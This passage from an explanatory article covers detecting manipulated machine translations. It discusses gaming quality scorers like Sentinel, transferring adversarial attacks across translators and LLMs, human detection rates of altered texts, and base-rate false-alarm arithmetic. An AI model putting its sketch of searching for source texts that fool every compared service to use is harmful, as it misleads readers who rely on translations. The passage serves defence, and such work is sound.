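Both kinds of score can be manipulated. Kalikman and colleagues altered texts so that Sentinel would rate them as hard, but human raters found only modest damage in NLLB's translations of them, so Sentinel can raise false alarms. The same method could be used to find wording that Sentinel rates as easy but translators get wrong. Kalikman and colleagues didn't try this, but a manipulator who knew that a service relied on Sentinel would have a reason to.

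Scores computed from the translation are also vulnerable, as the apparently inflated scores of the WMT entry trained with xCOMET suggest. Using only the scorer's output, a manipulator could search for source texts whose translations are false but still score highly.

### Asking a second translator

Unlike back-translation, comparing the output of several translators doesn't require the reader to know the source language. If a second service had included the birthday in the zoo's rules, the father could have seen the difference between the two English versions himself.

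Comparing two systems' translations works best against attacks built for one system. Wallace and colleagues built attacks on an ordinary model trained on public data, and most of them failed on Google's system, so a reader comparing the two translations would probably have seen them disagree. Emelin and colleagues inserted adjectives to make a model choose the wrong sense of a word, and these attacks also transferred poorly to other models.

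A second model can also reveal an ambiguity that the first model's semantic entropy doesn't. For example, two Qwen models gave opposite translations of Mo and colleagues' phrase about the cat and its owner.

Comparing the output of several translation tools can mislead, because the tools have learned from similar texts and often make the same mistakes. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated the two nurses who held the men's world record as women. In one of the Russian passages about who had nothing to throw to whom, six of seven tools confused the roles. There are only two ways to assign those roles, so tools that get them wrong agree with each other. A reader who took a majority vote would have become more confident in the false version.

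A manipulator who knows which services the reader compares can test a text on all of them before sending it. Finding a text that fools all of them is harder than fooling just one, but not impossible. In the MITRE experiments, attacks built on several models at once were more likely to work on another model.

If a French menu misspells "poisson grillé" (grilled fish) as "poison grillé", disagreement between translation systems might be the only clue. A neural machine translation model will probably output "grilled poison", while an LLM may guess that the cook meant fish. A reader who sees both versions will ask which is right.

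### How suspicious altered text looks to people

A person who reads the source text may notice something odd. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras measured how often this happens. They used four attack programs to alter English film reviews so that a classifier would misjudge whether a review was positive or negative. Crowdworkers then rated each text from 1 (certainly written by a human and unaltered) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer).

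| Text | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 2.05 | 17% |
| Synonyms, chosen by Alzantot's program | 2.23 | 21% |
| Synonyms, chosen by TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Misspellings | 2.55 | 30% |
| Replacements suggested by BERT | 2.68 | 35% |

Overall, the crowdworkers suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. Synonyms were the hardest to notice, and for both synonym programs the difference from the originals just missed statistical significance. The crowdworkers suspected misspelled texts more often, but the misspelling program could misspell up to half the words in a review, far more than a careful manipulator would.

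People also disagreed about which texts were suspicious. Three crowdworkers rated each of 315 texts, and all three gave the same rating to only 43.

Warning people made them more suspicious of all the texts but didn't help them much in spotting the altered ones. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told the crowdworkers that most of the texts had been altered. The average rating of altered texts rose from 2.42 to 2.64, but the rating of originals rose more, from 2.05 to 2.42.

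An earlier survey by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), which Tonni and colleagues describe, found a larger difference between altered and original texts. Its participants had to label each text "human-written" or "computer-altered", and they chose "computer-altered" for 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals. If every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, Tonni and colleagues' figure for altered texts is 71%, which is closer to that 60%, but their crowdworkers also suspected 61% of the originals.

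All of these participants read texts that someone had altered to fool a classifier. Attacks on machine translation may look different, and an ambiguous sentence contains no alteration to notice. The participants could also read the altered texts, whereas the victim of a manipulated translation usually can't read the source text, so someone else has to suspect the manipulation.

### Why most alarms would be false

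Even a good check produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Let $p$ be the share of texts that someone has manipulated, $s$ the share of those that the check detects, and $f$ the share of the other texts that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{manipulated} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1 - p)f}$$

In an invented example, 1 text in 10,000 is manipulated, and a check detects 90% of the manipulated texts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of a million texts, 100 are manipulated, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 19,998 of the other 999,900. Only 90 of the 20,088 flagged texts, or about 1 in 220, are manipulated.

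Existing methods would probably do worse. The next table uses the same invented figure of 100 manipulated texts in a million, with rates from the experiments above. SIT's detection rate for manipulated texts is unknown, so the table uses 100%, the most favorable value.

| Check | Manipulated texts flagged | Other texts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented check | 90 | 19,998 | about 1 in 220 |
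| Readers as suspicious as Tonni's crowdworkers | 27 | about 170,000 | about 1 in 6,300 |
| SIT, at its rate of warnings about Google | 100 | about 460,000 | about 1 in 4,600 |

Many of SIT's warnings would still point to real mistranslations, but almost all of these would be accidental.

Running a second check on the 20,088 flagged texts would reduce the false alarms. If it had the same invented rates as the first check and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 81 manipulated texts and 400 others would remain. One alarm in six would be real, but 19 of the 100 manipulated texts would get through, compared with 10 for a single check. In practice, the mistakes would overlap, because a sentence with unusual idioms or a rare name is likely to cause errors in both checks.

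The hypothetical check is more useful where manipulation is more likely. Suppose that 1 in 100 disputed contract clauses or incriminating posts is manipulated. Out of 10,000 such texts, the check flags 90 manipulated ones and 198 others, so almost a third of its flags are correct. A bilingual reviewer could read all 288 flagged texts, but could hardly read 20,088.

The check would still miss ten manipulated texts, and these might include the most cleverly manipulated ones. If an arrest or an asylum decision depends on a translation, a person should read the source text even when the check raises no alarm. The US health rule similarly requires human review of critical texts. The reviewer can use any alarms to see which sentences need the most attention.

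The reviewer should read the source text before the translation and write down every meaning the source could reasonably have. A reviewer who first reads the translation "I saw the child who had a telescope" may never notice that the original could also mean the speaker saw the child through a telescope.
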